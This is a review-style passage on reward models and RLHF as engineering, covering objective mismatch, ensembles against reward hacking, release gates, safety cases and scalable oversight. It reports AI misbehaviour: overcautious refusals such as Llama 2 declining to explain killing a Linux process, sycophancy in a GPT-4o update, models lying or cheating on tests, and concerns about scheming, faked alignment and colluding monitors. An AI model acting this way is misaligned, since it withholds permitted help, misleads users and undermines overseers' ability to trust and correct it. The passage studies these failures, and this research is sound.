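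Rahimi and Recht, however, had mainly asked for better experiments, not for theory first. In their follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they mainly meant the kind of experiment a physicist runs to isolate a cause. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post sympathetic to both sides, notes that LeCun was partly answering points Rahimi had not made.

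One of their examples shows why isolating a cause matters. The speech had presented a failed training run as a sign that the training method was unstable. A colleague then found that a change in rounding had turned one setting from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. The failure came from an ordinary bug, so a new training method would have been the wrong remedy.

Rahimi and Recht also described a leaky abstraction, where two parts that look separate depend on each other in ways nobody has written down. For example, researchers adjust a network's design until the usual optimiser can train it. An optimiser that fits the training data faster can then give worse results on new data, because the design suited the usual one. The poor PPO results from the best-scoring Llama-based reward models look like the same problem.

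*Google AI Expert*, a news report, describes some remedies that Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018. They suggested that researchers remove the parts of a new method one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on the results. Skywork's comparison of loss functions meets much of this standard, because it changes the loss function and keeps the rest of the method the same. But testing parts one at a time can miss how they interact. If two filters remove the same bad examples, dropping either one changes nothing, and a developer might wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

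### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue that "objective mismatch" is built into RLHF. They borrow the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses those predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best choices. In RLHF, developers train the reward model to match labels, train the policy to raise the reward, and evaluate the result for usefulness. These three objectives are not mathematically linked, so improving one may not improve the others.

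They give three causes. One is the common assumption in reinforcement learning that the model is improving as long as the reward is rising. Another is that evaluations cover only some of what people will use the model for. The last is the assumption that a reward model trained to predict people's choices is also a suitable target for optimisation.

The habit of trusting a rising reward does the most to hide the other two. Llama 2's chat model refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process?", a routine question about stopping a program, apparently because it treated "kill" as a request for help with violence. If a reward model gives too much credit for cautious phrases, training makes refusals more common, and the reward rises just as it would if the answers were improving. Unless an evaluation includes a harmless question with an alarming word, every number the developer sees will look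 good. Developers also spend extra compute searching for "stable" runs in which the reward keeps rising, and Lambert and Calandra think this makes a mismatch more likely.

"The Alignment Ceiling" suggests plotting the reward against separate evaluations during training to find where the two diverge. This is the easiest sign of objective mismatch to see, although in the paper's view the link between policy training and evaluation contributes least to the problem. Correcting the cause is harder for chatbots than in model-based reinforcement learning, where the term originated, because those agents receive a true reward from their environment and a chatbot doesn't.

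*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no new experiments. The evidence came from later studies, including experiments by Razin and colleagues.

### The argument in steps

The case for engineering builds on these findings:

1. No single metric can certify a reward model.
2. Results depend on how the parts of the system interact, so a fix that works in one place may fail in another.
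3. Other fields manage systems like this with engineering discipline.
4. Therefore alignment should adopt engineering discipline too.

The evidence for step 1 is very good. Accuracy doesn't measure the spread of the scores, is a poor guide to answers far from the test set, and is distorted by errors in the labels. But step 1 is a modest claim, since no single number certifies a bridge or a medicine either. An incomplete metric can still be useful. For example, RewardBench 2 identified the reward models trained on flipped labels, even though it could not rank the decent ones.

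Step 2 has good support if it is only a claim about what *may* fail. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone, but together they produced a sycophantic model. Some fixes do transfer, such as adding Skywork's preference data to Ai2's, but nobody knows in advance which ones will, and testing every possibility is impractical. Testing ten proposed changes one at a time takes ten training runs, testing them in pairs takes another 45, and covering every combination takes 1,024 in total.

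Engineers in older fields avoid this problem by limiting how parts can affect each other. A manufacturer can test a standard bolt alone because the rest of the structure depends only on the bolt's dimensions and strength. Reward models have no specification of the properties that the rest of the system depends on. Until they do, developers have to test the final combination as a whole every time, even if each part did well separately.

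Step 3 is the weakest because it considers only fields where engineering succeeded. An economy also has interacting parts and no single measure of health, and the forum post *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* points out that centuries of economic theory have not produced an economy immune to recessions. Medicine relies on controlled trials, and regulators often approve drugs before anyone knows how they work. Bridge builders also have advantages that alignment researchers lack, such as materials of measurable strength and a requirement that people can agree on.

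Even if the first three steps hold, they do not establish step 4. They show that tricks are not enough, but the problem may also be too hard for engineering. They do support the narrower conclusion that some engineering practices are worth adopting, whether or not they are sufficient, because they would have helped with past failures. For example, an engineer who traced each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec to a test would have noticed before the GPT-4o launch that no test covered sycophancy.

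LeCun's warning concerns a drawback of such discipline. If researchers had to justify every idea before trying it, they would try fewer. But they can still explore freely if strict requirements for justification apply mainly to public releases of models.

### Two traditions with one name

When people in AI companies call alignment an engineering problem, they usually mean machine-learning engineering, in which developers measure the model's behaviour, change the training, and measure again. Anthropic's work to stop its models resorting to blackmail is an example. The method is quick and has produced most of the visible progress, but it can correct only what somebody has thought to measure.

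Safety engineering is an older tradition that developed around aircraft, factories and other dangerous systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes its main activities as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. Safety engineers study a machine together with the setting in which people build and use it. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the branch called system safety, says an analyst must consider factors such as managers' attitudes, licensing and the law.

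Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses Leveson's work to criticise the International AI Safety Report (a review by 96 experts) and technical AI safety more broadly. He mainly argues that researchers confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does its job consistently, but safety depends on how all the parts of a system, including its users, behave together.

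Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system can be highly accurate and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation stays safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe sees RLHF as an addition to an existing model. It may make the model's answers more reliable, but that doesn't establish safety, because safety requirements have to be set for the particular use first and then translated into requirements for the model.

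Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical limits that steel places on a bridge builder, so developers keep adding functions and patching faults until nobody fully understands what the program should do. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case, and Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. He suggests that simpler models may often be more logical for safety-critical work.

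The GPT-4o update shows how the two traditions differ. A machine-learning engineer would see a missing measurement and add a sycophancy test. A safety engineer would also ask why good A/B results could outweigh the testers' unease, and who was using ChatGPT for personal advice. Dobbe argues that a developer who can foresee a malfunction should be responsible for preventing harm, since ordinary users often cannot spot the fault. Users are especially likely to miss flattery, which works best on people who don't notice it. OpenAI's later changes to its release process drew on both traditions.

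Dobbe argues persuasively that a model's test scores cannot show that a product is safe. His policy brief offers much less evidence that system safety can handle language models. System safety methods need a defined use, but people can use a chatbot for anything they think of. Avoiding general-purpose models in critical work would not help someone who asks one about their medication at home. The model's own behaviour also matters more as people delegate more work to it. A pilot can overrule a bad forecast, but people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts for hours without supervision. System safety would usefully treat this loss of control as a hazard in itself, but safety would still depend more on the agent's reliability.

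### Is there enough science to build on?

Engineers can give tolerances because they have theories of how materials behave. Critics reply that alignment has no comparable theories. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a web page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares today's field to alchemy. The page describes AI as nowhere near the stage of a mature discipline, which would have safety manuals and a thorough account of the pressures on a particular artificial mind as it gets smarter.

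LeCun's examples suggest that engineers can make progress before the underlying science is complete. *How hard a problem is alignment?* recounts how better valves, tests of materials, boiler codes and inspectors made steam engines safe. Much of this work went on while physicists were still developing thermodynamics. Readers had a similar dispute in the comments on Soares's essay *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. One objected that his complaint was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science once people built aeroplanes. Another replied that the Wright brothers were better placed to understand flight than researchers are to understand language models.

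Alignment has the beginnings of such a science. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-N held far beyond the data they fitted it to, and an engineer could use such a law to set a limit. But the curve describes a simulated gold reward, and the known bounds on how misleading a proxy can be depend on errors that developers cannot measure. The International AI Safety Report, as Dobbe notes, found that the best technical methods still lack the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees of other safety-critical fields. Many steam boilers also exploded before the rules improved, so steam is a comforting precedent only if AI developers can learn from failures too.

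### Whose requirements?

Someone has to set an engineering requirement, and people disagree about what a model should do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this makes RLHF's failures structural, so that better data or algorithms cannot fully repair them. Labellers may hold incompatible values, which the reward model has to merge into one score. Their labels record what they prefer, which does not settle what the model ought to do. The reward model is also fixed after training and has no further connection to the labellers' values until somebody retrains it.

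The fixed target is the easiest of these to change, since developers can collect new labels as the policy and its users change. The merging of values is harder to change, because an engineer can measure a conflict like the one between college applicants who need grant information and those who don't, but has no professional basis for resolving it. Lambert and Calandra likewise treat a reward model as a representation of human values as well as a training target. They cite a 2023 paper by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick on how reward modelling could draw on older research into quantifying preferences.

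*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* considers whom an AI might serve, including individual users, shareholders, a democratic majority and its developers. Serving any of them has serious drawbacks, and their demands conflict. The post concludes that people can never solve alignment permanently and must maintain it continually, as they would a marriage or an alliance. One commenter replied that a system able to do this managing and negotiating well would itself count as a solution.

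Alignment can be engineering even if it needs continual maintenance, since bridges need inspection for as long as they stand. The question of whom to serve is a real limit, but other engineers face it too. When a dam is built, a public authority decides how rare a flood the town must be able to survive, and the engineer shows whether the design meets that standard. Written requirements for a reward model could similarly state openly a choice that would otherwise sit inside a labelling guide. They cannot make the choice fair, and a company that writes its own requirements sets the standard for its own work, which the dam's engineer does not.

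### What a definition would leave out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to making engineering part of the definition of AI safety. Under what they call the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering. Studies of reward models would qualify, since they identify hazards. Philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power would not qualify, nor would a proposal to license models by the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think both should count, because the only test should be whether the work aims to prevent harm from AI.

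They expect the narrow definition to do practical damage. Funders would give the work it excludes a lower priority, governments would be less likely to consult the people who do that work, and a company could advertise its commitment to safety while ignoring them. The damage would be greatest for work on harms from autonomous agents, because traditional safety engineering has never dealt with anything similar. Dobbe widens engineering to include organisations and users, but this would not fully answer the objection, since a philosophical argument about power-seeking still uses no engineering methods.

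But Harding and Kirk-Giannini direct this criticism only at the claim that engineering defines the field. They distinguish that claim from the weaker view that AI developers should apply lessons from safety engineering, and the four-step argument relies only on this weaker view. A laboratory can trace its requirements to tests and investigate its failures while philosophers ask whether the requirements are right and legislators decide whether it may train the model.

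## What does engineering practice require for a reward model?

Before looking at any scores, a team needs to decide what its reward model must do, and it then needs to keep checking the model for as long as the product is in use. For example, a hypothetical company that sells accounting software wants an assistant to answer small-business owners' questions about bookkeeping and tax. It has a fine-tuned starting policy and plans to train it with PPO. The team's figures below are made up, but the reasons for its choices come from published experiments or older industries.

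### Stating the use and the failures that matter

The team begins with a hazard log, which safety engineers use to track what could cause harm and who is dealing with it. The three main hazards are that the assistant may confidently give a wrong deadline, agree with an owner who wrongly thinks an expense is deductible, or refuse a routine question because it mentions fraud. The team ranks false agreement highest, because the owner will probably be pleased with the answer and never report it.

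For each hazard, the team needs a requirement that a test could show the assistant doesn't meet. For false agreement, the team requires that the assistant agree with a user's false claim in no more than 1% of the conversations where a user makes one. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 such conversations without a failure. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000, which the team cannot afford.

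It therefore accepts some risk of rarer failures and names a manager who is responsible for that decision. Safety engineers call this residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains the British rule that the responsible person must reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

The accounting team can also use the log to decide where to avoid a reward model. A program can check a deadline or a sales-tax calculation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, left mathematics prompts out of its RLHF stage because programs could check those answers more reliably. When early experiments included them, results on a competition mathematics test fell by 2%. The accounting team likewise uses programs to check calculations and a reward model to judge explanations.

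### Testing on the team's own prompts

The team uses public benchmarks only to make a shortlist. For its own test, it collects 1,000 real customer questions and has the starting policy answer each one several times. Familiar prompts matter because a reward model can be unreliable outside its training data. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, though this was less of a problem with larger reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, reports that unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding, even with a strong open reward model.

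The evidence for testing on the policy's own answers is mixed, since Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The case for including answers that optimisation would favour is stronger. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly differed, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. The team therefore adds to the test set the answer that each candidate reward model ranks highest out of 64, since training will push the policy towards answers like these.

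Accountants then label the comparisons, and two of them label the same 400 independently so that the team can estimate the noise. Suppose they agree on 82%. If each makes random errors at the same rate e, then

2e(1 − e) = 0.18

and e is 10%. A reward model that matches 78% of one accountant's labels then has a true accuracy of (0.78 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or 85%.

This calculation treats all disagreement as noise. The team tests that assumption by having each accountant repeat 100 comparisons a week later. If the accountants agree with their own earlier answers much more often than with each other's, they are probably applying different standards, and the team should revise its labelling guide before paying for more labels.

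### Checking the spread of the scores

The shortlist has two public reward models, A and C. A scores higher on benchmarks but comes from a different model lineage than the policy. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can ruin PPO, so the team also trains a third candidate, B, by applying A's recipe to the team's own starting policy.

Accuracy does not show whether the scores differ enough to train on, so the team also measures the typical difference in score between a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and how much a score changes when someone rewords an answer without changing its content.

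| Reward model | Public benchmark | Accuracy on the team's test | Good–bad gap | Change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: best public model | 84 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B: A's recipe on the team's policy | 77 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C: smaller public model | 73 | 79% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

C's gap is barely larger than its change from rewording, and rescaling the scores would enlarge both, so the team drops C. It keeps A for comparison because it would have chosen A based on the benchmark.

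The team has to make these measurements within each prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated how well it could choose between answers to the same prompt. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help with that choice.

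### Running a trial with a separate judge

Good test results don't guarantee a good policy, so the team runs PPO briefly with A and with B. A gold judge compares each resulting policy with the starting policy on 400 prompts. The judge is a language model from another company, and the team gives it the tax authority's published guidance.

The judge needs to be separate from the reward model's training data, because a judge trained on the same labels can share the errors the trial is meant to find. Eisenstein and colleagues assessed their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on them. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

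A separate judge can still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge rated highly tended to get lower scores from the other. The accountants therefore check a sample of the gold judge's verdicts, particularly on questions with no single right answer.

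Before training starts, the team writes down when it will stop. It checks the policy every 30 steps, up to 600. It will stop early if the win rate is more than five points below its earlier peak at two checks in a row, or if the policy fails a hazard test. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a single low reading could be due to chance. The team fixes the rule in advance because the proxy reward will probably still be rising when it should stop, which will make someone want to continue.

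The team then retests the version with the best win rate on new prompts, since the highest of 20 noisy measurements is probably too high.

*Rufus-Air* describes similar monitoring in a real project. Its developers checked a reward-model score on a separate set of prompts every five steps and released the version from iteration 29. New prompts help to detect overfitting to the training prompts, but they don't reveal a general bias, because a reward model that overrates long answers will do so on new prompts too. The accounting team needs the gold judge to detect that kind of bias.

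A short trial can also lead the team to choose the wrong reward model. Razin and colleagues found that a wide spread of scores matters most early in training, and accuracy matters more later. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues had to double their PPO runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps for their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly with them. The team therefore compares A and B at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps. It also trains the better one to twice the planned divergence. If quality collapses just past the planned stopping point, the safety margin is too small.

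### How much do ensembles help?

The team could train several copies of B and combine their scores, in the hope that an answer which fools one copy will not fool the others. Coste and colleagues tested such ensembles with a simulated gold reward. Each had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

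mean − λ × variance

Suppose five copies of the reward model score a misleading answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score an honest answer 2.5. The misleading answer ranks higher by mean score, 3.0 to 2.5, but the honest one ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2.0. The honest answer also ranks higher if we subtract λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean, because the misleading answer's variance of 4 lowers its score to 1.0.

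With best-of-N, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward.

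Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each copy's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the mean minus variance/(2β). For the misleading answer with β = 1, the full formula gives 2.2, but the two-term version gives 1.0, which is lower than any copy's score. The variance penalty can therefore be too harsh on an answer that one copy rates very highly, and that copy will sometimes be right.

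Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results. In their summarisation task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. But all the models in an ensemble could share a bias. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data used a list format, yet after training with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries also doubled in length.

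Later work measured how much the members' errors overlap. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

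Some of those shared errors may be defensible, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the nine judges were also worth only about two independent votes on pairs from RewardBench.

Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a test on mathematics questions, five reward models together chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores was clearly better than taking the mean. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about stronger policies.

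They also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds one point for bullet points, their disagreement does not change, and the scores look exactly as they would if bullet points really made answers better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that, in training, a larger ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy still fits any bias the ensemble's members share.

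An ensemble needs less compute when its members share a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and cites earlier work that found no gain from a fourth or fifth member. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles resist reward hacking better when each member has its own small set of added weights than when members differ only in the scoring layer.

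Ensemble members from other model families would probably make more varied errors, but they could also bring back the lineage problem that the team trained B to avoid. The team settles for three copies of B trained with different seeds to provide the reward, and looks for greater variety in the tests it runs before release.

### Refreshing labels as the policy changes

As the policy changes, the original labels become a poorer guide to its answers. After each training round, the accountants label 300 new comparisons, and the team updates the reward model if its accuracy has fallen by more than five points. Half of the comparisons are chosen at random, and the other half contain answers that received an unusually high reward but a poor rating from the gold judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track this mismatch as a warning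 sign. The team does not choose comparisons by how much the copies of B disagree, because a 2022 study that Afrin and Shihab cite found this no better than choosing at random.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to update reward models without them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) introduced the method SAVE for this purpose. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. An added part of the reward model estimates the policy's average score on that prompt. SAVE treats answers well above this estimate as good and answers well below it as bad, ignores the rest, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. The policy then trains on the updated scores.

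In its best run, SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3. Further training on existing preference data raised it to 76.4, so SAVE's advantage was 0.9 points. When a different policy supplied the answers, SAVE reached only 76.7. Simply training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group brought almost no improvement.

The trained policies improved somewhat more. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model and 54.2% for a new policy trained with the improved one. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 30.2% to 33.9%. The policies had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and another language model judged the results.

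A more basic limitation of SAVE is that it uses the reward model's own scores to determine which answers count as good. If the reward model confidently overrates flattery, SAVE will label flattering answers as good and may strengthen the bias. The accounting team could use SAVE between rounds of human labelling, but not to replace that labelling, because false agreement is the hazard the team worries about most.

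### Why release tests must fail independently

A release gate is a test or judgement that a model must pass before users get it. The team needs several, because each will miss some faults. If two tests each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share becomes

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%, so 55 out of 1,000 faults would get past both tests instead of 10. A second test that misses 20% of faults, but independently of the first, would reduce the joint figure to 2%, so a test that misses more faults on its own can be the better addition.

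The team uses tests that work in different ways. Programs check figures and deadlines, the gold judge reads 300 conversations for each hazard, and accountants spend two days trying to get bad advice from the assistant. To see whether these tests miss the same things, the team adds 200 known bad answers to the test material. If two tests miss 20 each and their misses are independent, about two answers should be missed by both. Eleven joint misses would suggest a correlation of about 0.5. Real mistakes from earlier versions make the best test material, since reward models detect natural errors less reliably than invented ones.

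Every gate has an owner who can stop the release over a serious concern, even if all the scores are good. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the GPT-4o update.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. The paper compares seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. RLHF, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, share five of the seven:

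- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early on to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

Adding AI feedback to RLHF therefore provides much less protection than having two methods might suggest. The paper favours pairing debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. In its assessment, dangerous generalisation is the only one of the seven conditions that threatens both.

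These are judgements from a self-described exploratory analysis, not measured failure rates. For one method, iterated amplification, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion could defeat it. Nobody has yet shown that debate and representation engineering work together in a leading model. The analysis is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating the chance of a disaster.

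### Turning incidents into tests

Suppose a customer reports that the assistant agreed she could deduct the cost of a family holiday because she had answered work emails there. The team reproduces the conversation and uses the reward model to score the bad answer and a correct one. If the bad answer scores higher, the reward model needs new labels. If the correct answer scores higher, the fault is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the policy's training or the standing instructions.

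The team then writes 40 variants with different expenses, excuses and wording. Half go into the training data and half into a permanent test that every later version must pass. Without this split, the assistant could learn the particular cases and pass the test while still agreeing with other false claims. The team also records the incident in the hazard log and checks whether other gates should have caught it. Support for this step comes mainly from older safety practice, since experiments on reward models rarely follow a product after release.

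### Safety cases

The team still has to explain why all its evidence is enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. The accounting team's main claim is that the assistant is safe enough to answer small businesses' bookkeeping and tax questions in one country. The team supports this with a claim about each hazard, the evidence for that claim, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. The safety case would not cover payroll advice if the company added it later.

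Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argue that AI developers' approach leaves out much of what makes a safety case useful. Developers usually check whether tests have found anything dangerous once a model is finished. In older industries, engineers start the safety case during design and update it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the argument for its safety.

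They also point to gaps in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Without that reasoning, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

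The paper makes a strong case that AI developers call their work engineering without adopting much of engineering practice. It offers less evidence that the full practice would make language models safer. Engineers in older industries can derive requirements from existing standards. AI largely lacks such standards, which the paper counts among the biggest obstacles. The accounting team has an advantage because tax law settles many of the questions its assistant will face. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to set many more of its own standards.

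### Reward Reports

A safety case contains little about why the team chose this reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document called a Reward Report, which records what a reinforcement learning system is meant to optimise and the design choices behind it, and is updated as the system changes. Reward Reports build on model cards and datasheets, which describe models and datasets. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues) argues that model cards and datasheets treat a system as fixed, and so neglect feedback and the system's behaviour after deployment.

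The accounting team's report would explain why programs reward correct calculations, why the labelling guide marks down false agreement, and what change in the results would make the team reconsider. It would also give version numbers for the reward model, the judge's instructions and the rule for combining scores, since changing any of them changes what the policy learns.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* includes examples for the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. No AI developer appears to have adopted the format, and the Reward Reports website still advertises for interns to help build the project.

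## Can engineering work where people cannot check the answers?

Every practice the accounting team follows depends on someone recognising a wrong answer. An accountant can look up a deadline, and a customer who receives a penalty notice will complain. But AI companies also want models to do work that people struggle to judge, including research into whether the next model is safe. If nobody can tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, new labels will repeat the old mistakes, and a failure may never reach the hazard log.

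Researchers call the problem of supervising work that people cannot check scalable oversight. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that it is unsolved, but they disagree about how much ordinary testing and fixing can achieve without a solution, and whether AI systems can then do the remaining work.

### Catching and correcting misalignment

In early 2025, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied or cheated on tests so often that Leike wrote a worried internal memo at Anthropic. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic had used audits to find which behaviour to fix, and had fixed much of it with fairly simple additions to the training data.

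Leike does not expect such fixes to align a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. His immediate goal is a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they can trust to do it. Alignment researchers could follow its work because it would be in their own field. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with their abilities can too. He expects models to take on this research gradually, and by the time he wrote, Claude was already producing almost all of his team's research code.

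Sam Bowman's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a company might build a trustworthy model without first understanding alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model and audit it with many different methods. If they see a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Bowman is betting that this process will end after reasonably few rounds, and that a model which then passes is very likely to be aligned.

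The plan is machine-learning engineering with more safeguards. Bowman says developers' understanding will probably look more like today's machine learning than aerospace engineering, and he largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra resembles one iteration of his loop.

Bowman also explains how the loop could go wrong. Each retraining favours models that pass the tests, including any that pass because the tests miss their faults. Suppose a share p of training attempts produce a misaligned model, the tests miss such a model with probability m, and aligned models always pass. The share of passing models that are misaligned is then

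pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If 20% of attempts go wrong and the tests miss 5% of bad models, only 1.2% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts go wrong, 83% are. A developer doesn't know how often attempts go wrong, but the number of failed attempts is a clue. Getting a pass would take one or two attempts on average in the first case and about 17 in the second, so a pass after many failures should reassure people much less than an early one. The calculation also assumes that the tests keep missing the same share of bad models, but changes aimed at a particular warning sign could make the next fault harder to detect. Bowman thinks the loop could run thousands of times with excellent and varied tests, but that two or three tests might stop working after a handful of rounds.

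Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, is optimistic for a related reason. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he sketches four trends. Capabilities are growing exponentially. Alignment is improving, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, remains low. Society's readiness for AI is barely improving.

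Barak thinks models have arguably passed the level at which people alone can supervise them reliably, yet alignment keeps improving because developers can use models to monitor other models. A monitor that colluded with the model it was watching would be useless, so he considers the low rate of scheming perhaps the most important good news so far. He accepts that models can look more aligned than they are, since monitoring misses things and models may recognise tests, but he believes the gap is bounded. Critics answer that companies will keep training until the visible faults disappear, so a model will eventually look aligned whether or not it is.

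### Olah's scale and the untested cases

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale for how hard alignment might be. At the steam-engine level, engineers can make a useful machine safe by fixing faults as they appear. At the Apollo level, named after the Moon landings, success is possible but would take an enormous, deliberate effort. The P versus NP level is harder still, and is named after a computer science question that remains unsolved after decades of work. Nobody knows where alignment belongs on the scale, so each person's view is a set of probabilities across it.

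Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, puts much of his probability on alignment being about as hard as the Apollo program. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which Leike and Bowman commented on before publication, he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but argues that this is weak evidence about how hard alignment is. When people can read a transcript and see that a model cheated, they can change the training and check whether the change worked. Developers would succeed at this whether alignment was as hard as building the steam engine or as hard as the Apollo program.

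Hubinger considers the cases harder when a system's actions are too complex for people to understand or its faults are too subtle for them to catch. In November 2025, he thought models had not yet reached that point. People sometimes found it useful to have a model help them read long transcripts, but they could still understand what had happened.

Hubinger also worries about models that behave well for the wrong reasons and may behave badly where nobody can check. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three routes to such models would become a catastrophic problem.

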